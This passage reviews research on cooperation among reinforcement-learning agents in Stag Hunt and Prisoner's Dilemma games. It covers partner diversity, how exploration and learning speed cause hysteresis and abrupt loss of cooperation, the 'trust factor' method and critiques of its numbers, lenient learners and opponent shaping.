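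In Monster-Hunt, this agent was tested with partners it had not met in training. It hunted with partners that hunted and collected apples with those that didn't. In Agar.io, the partner switched between cooperation and competition halfway through an episode, and the agent changed its behaviour in response. The payoffs stayed the same throughout, so these tests concern a change of partner, not a change of game.

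An agent trained only with apple-eaters would have had no reason to look for signs of cooperation. Randomising the rewards produces partners with different preferences, whereas repeating the same training mostly produces copies of one partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses random rewards for this purpose in a soup-making game. Each agent receives its own random bonus or penalty for events such as picking up a plate or putting an onion in the pot. Rarer events get larger values so that they can influence behaviour as much as common ones. These bonuses and penalties are added to the reward for soup, and they are meant to create varied cooks, not to produce a particular equilibrium.

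Reading a partner's intentions in Monster-Hunt is also hard for some general-purpose models. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well fifteen models that process images and text could predict other agents' next moves. The best, OpenAI's o3, was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 29.3% for random guessing, and five models did worse than guessing. Much stronger models have appeared since.

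Varied partners can even produce cooperation where the payoffs alone don't support it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a simple fixed strategy drawn at random. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had. The learners came to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms tested, but ended up defecting when the researchers revealed the partner's identity or removed the fixed strategies.

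They tested the steps of their explanation separately. An agent that faces many fixed strategies learns to identify its partner within a game and respond in the most profitable way. This makes the agent exploitable. A second learner, trained against a frozen copy of it, learned to steer it into cooperating while taking more than an equal share of the reward. When two such exploiters played each other, their attempts to steer each other made both more cooperative.

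Tang and colleagues' adaptive agent also learned from fixed partners, so a new learning partner could presumably steer it. This should do little harm in a Stag Hunt, because the partner earns the most by getting the agent to hunt stag with it.

### One policy for every payoff

Training a separate pair of agents for each reward function takes a lot of computation, which a single policy that takes the payoffs as an input could avoid. Tang and colleagues tried this in Agar.io, drawing new reward weights for every episode. Training was unstable, and the policy collapsed to a single mode, behaving much the same whatever the weights were.

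One reason such a policy can fail is that the same network is trained on all the reward functions. Those with large, easily earned rewards produce the strongest updates, and the network begins to behave in ways that suit them under the other reward functions too. It then collects most of its experience from that behaviour and has few opportunities to learn what would work better under the others.

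The payoff table suggests a further difficulty, which would remain even if training were stable. If both agents start by hunting half the time on every table, a network that receives the payoffs as input will learn to play the risk-dominant action for each table. It will hunt where hunting is safe and forage when given h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = −5, so the original problem returns. Separately trained agents avoid this because their input doesn't show that the payoffs have changed. When they return to the original game, they keep hunting as they learned to do, and they are still rewarded for it.

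## Exploration, learning speed and abrupt loss of cooperation

Two selfish agents that keep learning after a change in payoffs will go on hunting if each hunts more often than the new threshold p*. This rule takes the hunting rate as given, but for many learners the rate depends on the payoffs and on how much the agents explore. If payoffs worsen gradually, the rate can stay almost constant until one small further change makes joint hunting collapse.

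### Smooth Q-learning and quantal response equilibrium

In a game with a payoff table, a Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. After each round, it moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received. One common way to explore is softmax, in which the agent hunts with probability

x = 1 / (1 + exp[−(Q_hunt − Q_forage) / T]).

The temperature T sets how much a softmax agent explores. If the agent estimates that hunting earns 1 more than foraging, it hunts 99.3% of the time at T = 0.2 and 73% at T = 1. It makes a mistake less often when the mistake would reduce its payoff more.

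Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, analyse a continuous version called smooth Q-learning. With two actions, the equation is simplest in terms of the log odds of hunting, ln(x/(1 − x)). If the partner hunts with probability y, an agent's log odds change at a rate proportional to

y(h − c) − (1 − y)(m − g) − T ln(x/(1 − x)).

The first two terms give the average advantage of hunting over foraging. The last term pulls the agent back towards choosing at random, more strongly the more one-sided its behaviour is. A strong tendency to hunt therefore weakens unless the payoff from hunting stays clearly higher than the payoff from foraging.

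If this expression is zero for both agents, the pair is a quantal response equilibrium. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995, and *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) uses it to model people who don't always choose the best action. Each player responds to the other's actual mix of actions, including mistakes. As the temperature T approaches zero, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria. When T is very high, there is only one equilibrium, in which both players choose almost at random.

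Leonardos and Piliouras prove that smooth Q-learning with fixed exploration rates converges to quantal response equilibria in every weighted potential game. In such a game, any player's gain from switching actions is proportional to the change in a single function, the potential, with a fixed ratio for each player. For a Stag Hunt, the potential can be h − c when both hunt, m − g when both forage and 0 when they differ. Learning increases the sum of this function and a bonus for randomness. With g = −2 in the running example, the potential has peaks of 1 at joint hunting and 3 at joint foraging, even though joint foraging pays half as much.

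### A small change in payoffs with a large effect

Suppose both agents hunt with the same probability x. They stop changing when

T ln(x/(1 − x)) = x(h − c) − (1 − x)(m − g).

In the running example (h = 2, c = m = 1) with T = 0.2 and g = 0, the equation has three solutions: 0.7%, 50% and 99.3%. The outer two are stable, and the middle one separates their basins of attraction.

| g | p* | Stable hunting rate | Boundary | Stable foraging outcome: hunting rate |
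|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 99.3% | none | none |
| 0 | 50% | 99.3% | 50% | 0.7% |
| −5 | 85.7% | 99.1% | 93.2% | almost 0 |
| −9 | 90.9% | 98.4% | 97.9% | almost 0 |
| −10 | 91.7% | none | none | almost 0 |

As g falls, the boundary rises until it meets the stable hunting rate and both disappear. At the meeting point, a small drop in x reduces the advantage of hunting exactly as fast as it reduces the pull towards randomness, which gives the extra condition T = (2 − g)x(1 − x). Solving the two equations together shows that cooperation collapses at g ≈ −9.12, when both agents still hunt 98.2% of the time. The equations have a second solution at g ≈ 0.42, where foraging stops being stable and foragers already hunt about 15% of the time.

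If g falls slowly from 0 to −10, the agents hunt almost all the time until g passes −9.1, and then they switch to foraging. When g returns to 0, they are still foraging, although they hunted at that value before. They start hunting again only if g rises above about 0.42. This dependence of the outcome on the path taken is called hysteresis, and economists have looked for it in people too.

The hunting rate gives little warning of the collapse, because it falls by only about one percentage point between g = 0 and that point. Just before the collapse, it is still well above the selfish threshold of 91%. Exceeding the threshold isn't enough, because a softmax learner keeps up the habit of hunting only if hunting is clearly more profitable. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) describes similar tipping points in other games and suggests that a society might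 do well to keep away from them, even if this lowers its total payoff.

Learning speed determines whether a pair's cooperation survives a temporary fall in g. If g drops at once from 0 to −10 and each update changes the log odds by a tenth of the expression above, the hunting rate takes about 620 updates on average to fall from 99.3% to 91.7%, and then fewer than 20 more to reach 50%. If g returns to 0 before that, the pair is still above the boundary for g = 0 and recovers. Agents that learn half as fast take twice as long to reach 50%. Slow learning therefore protects an established habit from a brief shock, although it doesn't change where the collapse occurs. It would also delay recovery for a pair that has already begun to forage.

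### What a burst of exploration does

The payoffs can also stay the same while the temperature changes. In the running example, the highest temperature at which joint hunting survives depends on g:

| g | Highest temperature | Hunting rate just before hunting disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | declines gradually to 50% |
| −2 | 0.28 | 92% |
| −6 | 0.22 | 97% |
| −10 | 0.20 | 98% |

A theorem by Leonardos and Piliouras explains the jumps. If p* is above one half in a symmetric Stag Hunt, no symmetric equilibrium has a hunting rate between one half and p*, whatever the temperature. The agents can't settle in that gap, so when a pair is pushed out of hunting, its hunting rate must drop from above p* to below one half. At g = 0, p* is one half, so there is no gap and no jump.

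Lowering the temperature again doesn't restore hunting. At high temperatures, the only equilibrium lies slightly below one half, on the foraging side of the gap, and it moves towards joint foraging as exploration declines. Leonardos and Piliouras demonstrated this with h = 3, c = 2, m = 1.5 and g = 0, for which p* is 0.6. They started two agents near joint hunting, raised exploration and then reduced it to zero. The agents ended up foraging permanently, at half their former payoff. If both agents share one temperature, the equation above gives about 0.36 as the temperature beyond which they don't return to hunting.

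A large enough burst of exploration by just one agent can end cooperation. An agent choosing at random hunts only half the time, which is below its partner's threshold of 0.6, so the partner learns to forage. By the time the first agent stops exploring, its partner no longer hunts.

The same burst can lead a foraging pair to cooperate when p* is below one half. Leonardos and Piliouras construct two games with h = 2M, c = 2M − 1 and m = 2, where M can be arbitrarily large. In the first, g = 0 and the threshold is 2/3, so a burst of exploration can turn hunters into foragers and divide their payoff by M. In the second, g = 1.5 and the threshold is 1/3, so a burst can turn foragers into hunters and multiply their payoff by M. Increasing M raises h and c equally, which leaves p* unchanged, so the larger reward for hunting together doesn't affect which way the pair goes.

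In larger games, a burst of exploration can erase the influence of the starting point without leading to the best outcome. In one game with ten actions per player, every run ended at a potential of 9.561, below the maximum of 10, even when it had started near that maximum. Still, a designer can use hysteresis deliberately. In a two-action example from *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017), temporarily raising one agent's temperature moves the pair out of an inefficient equilibrium, and the pair stays out when the temperature returns to its old value.

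### The exploration floor

Many Q-learners, including those in the gifting experiments, explore by a simpler rule called ε-greedy. They pick an action at random with probability ε and otherwise take the action with the higher estimated value. While ε stays fixed, such an agent hunts with probability at most 1 − ε/2, because half of its random picks are foraging.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the conditions under which a pair of such learners is stable. In the notation used here, joint hunting is stable only if

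p* < 1 − ε/2.

An agent that picks at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1) hunts at most 95% of the time. In the running example, p* reaches 0.95 at g = −18, so cooperation can't last once g is below that. Foragers also pick at random 10% of the time, but this makes them hunt only 5% of the time, so they start to prefer hunting only when p* falls below 0.05, which requires g to rise above about 0.95. Hysteresis therefore occurs under this rule too, over an even wider range of payoffs than in the softmax example.

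The form of exploration also determines how much one prosocial agent can help. Suppose an agent with α = 0.5 has a selfish partner, and both use softmax at T = 0.2. At g = −10, the prosocial agent values hunting with a reliable partner 6.5 more than foraging, because foraging would leave its partner to hunt alone. A selfish agent values it only 1 more. The prosocial agent therefore almost never forages by mistake, and its partner hunts 99.3% of the time at payoffs where cooperation between two selfish agents would have collapsed. Hunting remains a stable outcome for the pair however far g falls, because the prosocial agent forages by mistake less often as the harm to its partner grows.

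An ε-greedy prosocial agent has no such advantage. With ε = 0.1, it still forages 5% of the time, and below g = −18 this is enough to make its selfish partner forage. The prosocial agent then faces a partner that hunts only 5% of the time, and it gives up too. Making both agents prosocial avoids the problem, because their thresholds stay below one half. (A partner that behaves erratically without learning raises further difficulties.)

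Too little exploration can make cooperation look more secure than it is. Geng and colleagues examined a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Two ε-greedy learners that started with the same sufficiently optimistic estimates could keep cooperating most of the time if ε was below about 0.29, even though defecting always gave a higher payoff, because they tried defection too rarely to value it accurately. Above that exploration rate, both learned to defect. If a Stag Hunt turned into a Prisoner's Dilemma, continued cooperation might therefore reflect poor estimates rather than a lasting reason to cooperate.

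### Exploration that removes the bad outcome

Exploration had the opposite effect in a second 2026 paper, *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. Geng, Chen and colleagues studied two agents whose behaviour changes their environment. While the environment is prosperous, the agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 5. If either defects, the environment becomes degraded and both earn nothing until it recovers. It has a 5% chance of recovering at each step, whatever they do.

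The agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which a critic guides changes to the policy. A bonus for randomness, with weight η, played the same role as T. Each step into the future reduced the value of a reward by 10%. Geng and colleagues compared four exploration rates:

- At η = 0.5, about half of the starting policies led to cooperation and the rest to defection.
- At η = 1.5, every starting policy that mixed the two actions led to cooperation.
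- At η = 3 and η = 5.5, exploration was strong enough to undermine cooperation. By the paper's equilibrium condition, a second stable outcome exists at 3 in which both agents cooperate only about 52% of the time, and at 5.5 the only outcome is close to random.

Moderate exploration favoured cooperation here, although it destroyed hunting in the example above, because it pulls the agents towards choosing at random, where cooperation is slightly better. Concern for the future makes this game resemble a Stag Hunt, because cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner helps to keep the environment prosperous. When both agents choose at random, cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 1 but raises the chance of staying prosperous from 0 to 50%, which is worth about 1.10 in future rewards. Hunting is likewise the better choice at that point when p* is below one half.

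This advantage depends on the agents' patience. If each step halved the value of a reward, the same improvement in prospects would be worth only about 0.56, and exploration would push the agents towards defection.

Geng and colleagues add that exploration makes agents forget past payoff differences, whose influence fades over a time proportional to 1/η. At η = 1.5, a pair that has learned to defect can therefore return to cooperation. With weak exploration, the pair may keep defecting even though cooperation would be stable if they returned to it. Each run used a fixed exploration rate and fixed payoffs, so the experiment shows which outcomes agents can recover from, but it doesn't test recovery from a change in payoffs.

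### Slow learners that make mistakes

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) examines learning speed in a repeated Stag Hunt. Two agents that don't know the payoffs start by hunting half the time. After each round, an agent becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took. The size of the increase depends on its learning rate and the total reward that action has earned so far. An agent may also mistakenly take the opposite of the action it selected. For each setting, the study ran 1,000 simulations of up to 100,000 rounds.

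In the main comparison, a stag was worth four times as much as a hare, and hunting it alone earned nothing. At the maximum learning rate of 1 and with no errors, the average final probability of choosing the stag was about 0.5. It was about 0.9 when both agents had a learning rate of 0.1, and a slow learner also helped a fast one when the two were paired.

Fast learners settle on an action too soon. With a learning rate of 1, two agents that happen to hunt in the first round will then hunt with certainty. If they forage instead, each becomes more likely to forage again, and they may stop hunting before they learn what a joint hunt is worth. Slow learners have time to try all the combinations of actions, so their behaviour depends more on average rewards and less on early luck.

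Those averages favour hunting in this game. With h = 4, c = m = 1 and g = 0, the threshold is 0.25, so hunting is risk-dominant, although the paper calls foraging risk-dominant. Against a random partner, an agent earns 2 on average by hunting and 1 by foraging. If the stag were worth less than twice as much as the hare, foraging would earn more on average, and slow learning should then lead agents to forage more reliably. The result therefore supports preferring slow learners when hunting is the better choice against a random partner, but not in the harsh versions of the running example.

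Errors helped fast learners most when each agent made them 20% to 30% of the time. Rarer errors left more pairs stuck with their early choices, and more frequent errors made it hard to learn anything. With a learning rate of 0.1, the favourable range was wider, at roughly 0% to 50%.

But permanent errors lower the agents' payoffs. The reported probabilities describe what agents intend to do, before any errors. Two agents that always intend to hunt but err a quarter of the time hunt 75% of the time and earn an average of 2.5 per round, compared with 4 without errors. Stopping the errors once the agents had learned to hunt would avoid this loss.

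The study also compares its agents with 45 pairs of people who played 5,186 rounds of a related game. The agents and the people both chose the stag in 56% of rounds. Unlike the agents, the people could watch each other move towards a target, so the similarity is only weak evidence that people learn by the same rule.

### When noise helps and when it hurts

Noise can move a pair of agents from foraging to hunting or from hunting to foraging, and its overall effect depends on which outcome is easier to leave. Constant random choices and bursts of exploration tend to favour the risk-dominant outcome, because they bring each agent's probability of hunting closer to 50%.

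Noise in the agents' estimates can instead lead them to cooperate. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues trained Q-learners in a Stag Hunt with h = 4, c = 2, m = 1 and g = 0. The learners started out foraging and updated their estimates after every batch of rounds. When batches were small, chance variation in the rewards soon led them to hunt, but when batches were large, the averages were so accurate that the learners kept foraging.

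For batches of B rounds and a learning rate λ, the chance of leaving each outcome is roughly

- from hunting: exp[−B(h − c)² / (λ(c − m)²)]
- from foraging: exp[−B(m − g)² / (λ(h − g)²)]

These approximations assume that exploration is rare but that each batch still contains many random choices. In this game, the ratios of squared payoffs are 4 for leaving hunting and 1/16 for leaving foraging, so the noise almost entirely favours hunting. Agents that are foraging have little information about hunting, so a few lucky joint hunts can greatly raise their estimate of it, whereas the estimate of foraging among agents that are hunting varies only between c and m.

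Geng and colleagues conclude that the system spends more time cooperating if hunting is risk-dominant, as it is here, but their formula shows that this isn't necessary. If g falls to −2, foraging becomes risk-dominant, yet the ratios are 4 and 1/4, which still favour hunting. However, the analysis uses a single pair of estimates for both players, so they switch together without either waiting for the other. Two separate learners would probably find it harder to leave foraging.

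In repeated games, too, neither slower learning nor more exploration favours cooperation by itself. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, studied learners that remember the previous round of a Prisoner's Dilemma and move their working estimates only part of the way towards newly learned ones. Smaller steps made either cooperation or defection more likely, depending on which one the gaps between the two actions' estimated values favoured. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) finds that agents that explore more must value the future more for cooperation to dominate.

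Moderate noise may work best when too little leaves agents stuck and too much prevents them from coordinating. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in a game where many agents decide each night whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only if most of the others stay at home. At low temperatures, where choices had little noise, the agents got stuck in partly coordinated patterns. At moderate temperatures, they could coordinate optimally if they valued both past experience and future rewards. At high temperatures, they used the bar less efficiently than if each had tossed a coin.

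## Keeping cooperation when the partner behaves erratically

Two agents that start hunting together may not continue. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) treat keeping cooperation as a separate problem from finding it. By their definition, an agent retains cooperation over a period if its probability of hunting never falls below p*. They argue that learning agents fail to do this because each agent's learning and exploration make it unpredictable to the other.

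### How exploration can look like desertion

An agent that sees only its partner's actions and its own reward can't tell from one round whether a partner that foraged was exploring or has stopped hunting for good. Ganguly and colleagues' main example has h = 5, c = m = 2 and g = −5, so p* is 0.7. Suppose the partner hunts 95% of the time and the agent always hunts, for an average reward of 4.5. A joint hunt beats that average by 0.5, while a lone hunt falls 9.5 short, so one exploratory choice by the partner discourages hunting as much as nineteen joint hunts encourage it. Hunting is still much better than foraging, but several lone hunts close together can lower the agent's hunting rate, which gives the partner a reason to hunt less.

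The noise matters most near the threshold. If the partner hunts 75% of the time, hunting earns only 0.5 more than foraging on average, but its reward has a standard deviation of 4.3. An agent would need about 75 hunts for the standard error of its estimate to fall to the size of that advantage.

Ganguly and colleagues say that cooperation collapses irreversibly once the agent's own hunting rate falls below p*. That is true of two identical learners, but an agent that hunts 60% of the time will learn to hunt more if its partner hunts 95% of the time. In their formula for the collapse, the agent's hunting rate also approaches p* from above but never crosses it.

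### Why caution makes things worse

Ganguly and colleagues show that it backfires to make an agent cautious about an unpredictable partner, for example by subtracting a penalty from the value of any action whose reward varies. Foraging always earns 2 in their game, so the penalty applies only to hunting, the cooperative action.

If the penalty is β times the standard deviation of the reward, hunting becomes worthwhile when the partner's hunting rate q satisfies

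q − p* > β√(q(1 − q)).

The right side is positive, so the threshold rises. In the example it goes from 0.70 to about 0.74 with β = 0.1 and to 0.94 with β = 1. The paper's formula gives 0.705 and 0.746 because it divides the increase by h − g, which is 10 here. This appears to be a mistake, and it understates the paper's case. The rise agrees with Mohammadi and colleagues' result that risk aversion shrinks the hunting basin.

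### The trust factor

Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the rewards alone and shrinking the updates that follow a hunt. The agent keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its partner hunts, and multiplies the r − b term of each hunting update by a trust factor

τ = 1 / (1 + βσ²), where σ² = p̂(1 − p̂).

Updates after foraging stay at full size. Because σ² is at most one quarter, τ lies between 0.8 and 1 when β is 1. τ is lowest when the partner seems to hunt half the time and rises to 1 as the partner becomes predictable. The agent doesn't need to know its partner's rewards, policy or learning rule. The full algorithm also adjusts β during training, raising it when rewards fall.

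Does this lower the hunting threshold, as the paper's Theorem 6 states? Let Q be the average reward from hunting with the current partner, m the reward from foraging and b the baseline. With two actions, the average update makes hunting more likely when

τ(Q − b) > m − b.

Suppose the baseline equals the agent's expected reward, xQ + (1 − x)m, where x is its probability of hunting. The left side minus the right side is then

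(Q − m)[x + τ(1 − x)].

The bracket is always positive, so the trust factor changes the size of the average update but not its sign. The agent still learns to hunt exactly when Q is greater than m, and the threshold stays at p*.

The threshold moves only if the baseline differs from the expected reward. With a fixed baseline, hunting becomes more likely when Q is greater than m − βσ²(b − m), so a baseline above the foraging payoff favours hunting and one below it favours foraging. In the example with β = 1, and assuming p̂ is accurate, the thresholds are:

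| Baseline | Hunting threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 (the foraging payoff) | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 5 (the joint-hunt payoff) | 0.63 |

The algorithm uses the mean of past rewards as its baseline, which lags behind current rewards. After a long spell of joint hunting, the baseline is close to 5. If the partner's hunting rate then drops to 0.68, hunting pays slightly less than foraging, but the agent keeps learning to hunt until the baseline catches up. This could keep a pair cooperating through a brief disturbance. Agents that start by hunting half the time have a baseline of about 1, and for them the same factor makes hunting slightly harder to learn. So the method may well help agents maintain cooperation, as Ganguly and colleagues intend, but only temporarily, and it doesn't help them establish it. PPO normally takes its baseline from a critic, and an accurate critic would remove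 the effect.

The published numbers raise further doubts. Theorem 6 puts the new threshold at approximately p* − βp*(1 − p*)/(h − g), which matches the calculation above if the baseline exceeds the foraging payoff by exactly 1. For the example, this formula gives 0.679, but the paper's table has 0.58. Reaching 0.58 would require a baseline of about 6.9, higher than any payoff in the game. The table has a similar error for the second game (0.45 instead of 0.552), but its value for the third game agrees with the formula.

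### What the experiment tested

Ganguly and colleagues trained agents for 3,000 episodes with a partner that drew a new random mix of hunting and foraging at every step. Ordinary PPO ended up hunting about 63% of the time, while PPO with the trust factor and β = 1 settled on hunting. When the experimenters added noise to the partner's mix, PPO with the trust factor still hunted more than 92% of the time, compared with about 75% for ordinary PPO. With β = −1, which enlarges hunting updates, agents hunted only about 10% of the time. These differences are large for a multiplier that stays between 0.8 and 1.34, and the threshold analysis doesn't explain them.

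The partner in this experiment didn't learn, so the agent couldn't influence how often the partner hunted. The experiment would have tested retention more directly if the agents had first learned to cooperate with a reliable partner and then faced a disturbance. If the random mixes treated the two actions alike, the partner hunted half the time on average. In the example game, an agent with such a partner earns an average of 0 by hunting and 2 by foraging, so it would do better for itself by foraging. But the pair's average combined reward would be 3.5 if the agent always hunted and 0.5 if it always foraged, because the partner would never hunt alone if the agent always hunted. The paper measures success by combined reward, so its method could score well while lowering the agent's own payoff.

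It is also unclear which sign of β the paper recommends. Its description of the method associates positive β with sensitivity to risk and negative β with risk-seeking, but the main experiment labels β = 1 risk-seeking and β = −1 risk-averse. An appendix reverses the labels again. Agents with β = 1 and β = 2 did worst there, and their hunting fell to about 50% when partner noise reached 40%. The appendix may have applied β to rewards instead of updates, which would remove the contradiction. But its risk-neutral agents kept hunting more than 90% of the time under the same noise, which conflicts with the paper's main argument that such agents lose cooperation.

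The list of contributions includes the claim that prosocial baselines collapse under severe partner noise, but PPO is the only baseline in the reported comparisons. There is reason to expect that prosocial baselines would not collapse, since setting α = 0.5 in the example game lowers the threshold from 0.70 to 0.35, far more than the trust factor does at β = 1.

### Optimistic and lenient learners

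An older family of methods gives less weight to bad results. While a partner is still exploring, a low reward from hunting may be a poor guide to what hunting will earn later. Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, modelled agents that forgive low rewards caused by a mismatched partner. Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls (2011), in *Empirical and Theoretical Support for Lenient Learning*, tested the idea in a Stag Hunt with h = 1, c = m = 2/3 and g = 0. Their agent collects several rewards for an action and updates its estimate with only the highest. Pairs of lenient agents had a larger hunting basin than pairs of ordinary ones. The agents also had to correct for updating rarely chosen actions less often, because otherwise the result depended on their initial estimates.

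*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes hysteretic learners, which use a smaller learning rate when an estimate falls than when it rises. The effect of each kind of optimism is easy to calculate when c = m, as in the running example. If an agent keeps the best of κ rewards, its threshold becomes 1 − (1 − p*)^(1/κ). Hysteresis multiplies the odds p*/(1 − p*) by the ratio of the smaller learning rate to the larger. The table shows how often the partner must hunt before the agent's estimates favour hunting.

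| g | Ordinary learner | Best of 2 rewards | Best of 5 rewards | Falls learned at one tenth the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| −6 | 0.875 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| −10 | 0.917 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Ganguly and colleagues say that such methods are good at discovering cooperation but have no principled way of retaining it. The table suggests that retaining it depends on whether the optimism is permanent. A permanently optimistic agent keeps its lower threshold, so it keeps hunting with a partner that has become unreliable. This can reduce its payoff. At g = −10, a hysteretic agent would keep hunting with a partner that hunts 60% of the time, earning −2.8 on average when it could earn 1 by foraging.

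Many lenient learners lose their optimism by design. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version in which an agent ignores a downward update with probability 1 − exp(−KT), where K is a constant and T is a temperature that decays as the agent gains experience with that action. On average, this works like hysteresis with a ratio of exp(−KT). If KT starts at 2, the threshold at g = −10 starts at about 0.60 and rises to 0.917 as T decays. A pair that hunts only 90% of the time by then will start learning to forage. Ganguly and colleagues call this loss the "Optimist's Hangover".

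An agent that stays optimistic overvalues actions whose rewards are noisy for reasons unrelated to the partner. If foraging gave a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, a hysteretic agent with the same one-tenth ratio would value it at about 1.8 instead of 1. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the resulting dilemma for lenient agents, which can stay lenient and be misled by lucky rewards, or start averaging and abandon the cooperative action. The paper's method filters out punishments caused by miscoordination instead of forgiving all low rewards. It consistently found the best joint policy in a grid world where two firefighters had to coordinate, even with noisy rewards.

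*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives optimism a more formal basis. Its agents evaluate a policy as if everyone could depart from it towards better actions, with a penalty that grows with the size of the departure. For one common choice of penalty, this is equivalent to the risk-seeking formula (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] that Mohammadi and colleagues used. In the running example with β = 1, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.37 at g = −10, and the threshold stays at about that level however far g falls, because a very bad outcome contributes almost nothing to the exponential average.

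Zhang and colleagues prove their results only for agents that share a reward, which excludes a Stag Hunt where one agent forages while the other hunts alone. In their grid world, two agents had to meet at a location where a partner's mistake penalized both by 10. Ordinary learners mostly settled at a safer location with a lower reward, while optimistic learners went to the better one. In a second task, two agents tilted a table together to balance a ball on it. The best optimistic version scored 169.2, against 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. Each method had ten runs, and the standard deviations for the optimistic version and hysteretic learning were about 2, so the difference between those two could be due to chance.

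### Anticipating how the partner learns

Optimistic agents discount their partner's mistakes but don't try to change its behaviour. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, proposed a more active approach called LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner will take an ordinary gradient step next, and chooses its own update to increase what it will earn after that step.

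The Stag Hunt shows why this favours cooperation. Suppose c = m and each agent adjusts its hunting probability directly. If an agent hunts slightly more, its partner's incentive to hunt rises in proportion to h − g. Each increase in the partner's hunting is in turn worth h − g to the agent whenever it hunts. Following the original LOLA update, the agent learns to hunt more when

y > p* − η(h − g)x,

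where y and x are the partner's and agent's hunting probabilities and η is the partner's learning rate. At g = −10, with η = 0.01 and x = 0.9, the threshold falls from 0.917 to 0.809. The effect is strongest for an agent that already hunts, so it should be better at maintaining cooperation than at starting it. It also depends on the partner learning as expected. If the partner's behaviour is random, hunting more teaches it nothing, and the agent has lowered its threshold for no benefit.

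Later work has tried to correct this and other weaknesses:

- *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA can push agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached, because the shaping term need not vanish there. In the simplified Stag Hunt above, the extra term always points towards hunting, so it wouldn't disrupt a pair that hunts together.
- *COLA* (2022) points out that two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is an ordinary learner. COLA looks for updates that are consistent with each other.
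- *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) influences what partners believe about one another instead of acting directly on their policy parameters. It improved behaviour in some controlled games, but results in richer ones were sensitive to the quality of the critic and the scale of the gradients.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several learning methods in a repeated Stag Hunt where joint hunting paid 4, hunting alone paid 0 and foraging beside a hunter paid 3. Each pairing played 50 matches of 20 rounds, and most agents updated between matches. Ordinary learners did poorly with copies of themselves, scoring 0.10 on a scale where the best method scored 1 and the worst 0. They earned 3.94 per round when paired with M-FOS, which learns over many matches how to influence a partner, and 3.73 when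 paired with LOLA, which used a model of its partner built from observed actions. One suitable partner can therefore be enough for cooperation, as with a prosocial agent.

Lee and colleagues' own method learns an update rule in advance. They applied a rule trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma to the Stag Hunt without further training. The agent's policy started afresh, so only the update rule carried over. The agent averaged 3.42, fifth out of seven, although it earned more than its opponent in every pairing. In this game, an agent can earn more than its partner only by foraging while the partner hunts, and both then earn less than they would by hunting together. Ordinary learners earned only 2.49 with this agent. In a version of the tournament with one fewer method, a rule trained on the Stag Hunt itself scored 0.25 more.

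Modelling a partner's learning rule isn't always necessary, as Weis and colleagues found when they trained agents with varied partners.

### Inferring what the partner meant to do

When a partner sometimes fails to carry out the action it chose, an agent can try to infer the intention behind what it sees. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built agents that do this. In their games, each intended action flips to the opposite one with probability ε. An agent that believes its partner intends to cooperate with probability p, and then sees it defect, calculates the chance that this was an accident as

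εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

An accident is the more likely explanation only when p, the agent's prior confidence in its partner, is greater than 1 − ε, where ε is the noise rate. With 5% noise, the agent must have been more than 95% confident. In the full method, the agent weighs evidence over several rounds and learns how its partner responds to past outcomes.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of these agents cooperated in about 80% of rounds with 5% noise and 60% with 10%, but only 25% with 15%. Cooperation declined more gradually among agents that took every action at face value, and they did better at 15% noise. Mahadew and Shock attribute the first group's sharp drop to accurate inference by both agents. Once one retaliates after an accident, the other correctly recognises the retaliation as deliberate and retaliates too. Cooperation didn't collapse with a partner that always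 copied the agent's previous move.

Slower learning helped here too, because frequent revisions gave accidents too much influence. In preliminary runs with 10% noise, both agents cooperated 74% of the time when they revised their models of each other every 50 rounds, compared with 17% when they revised them every 5 rounds.

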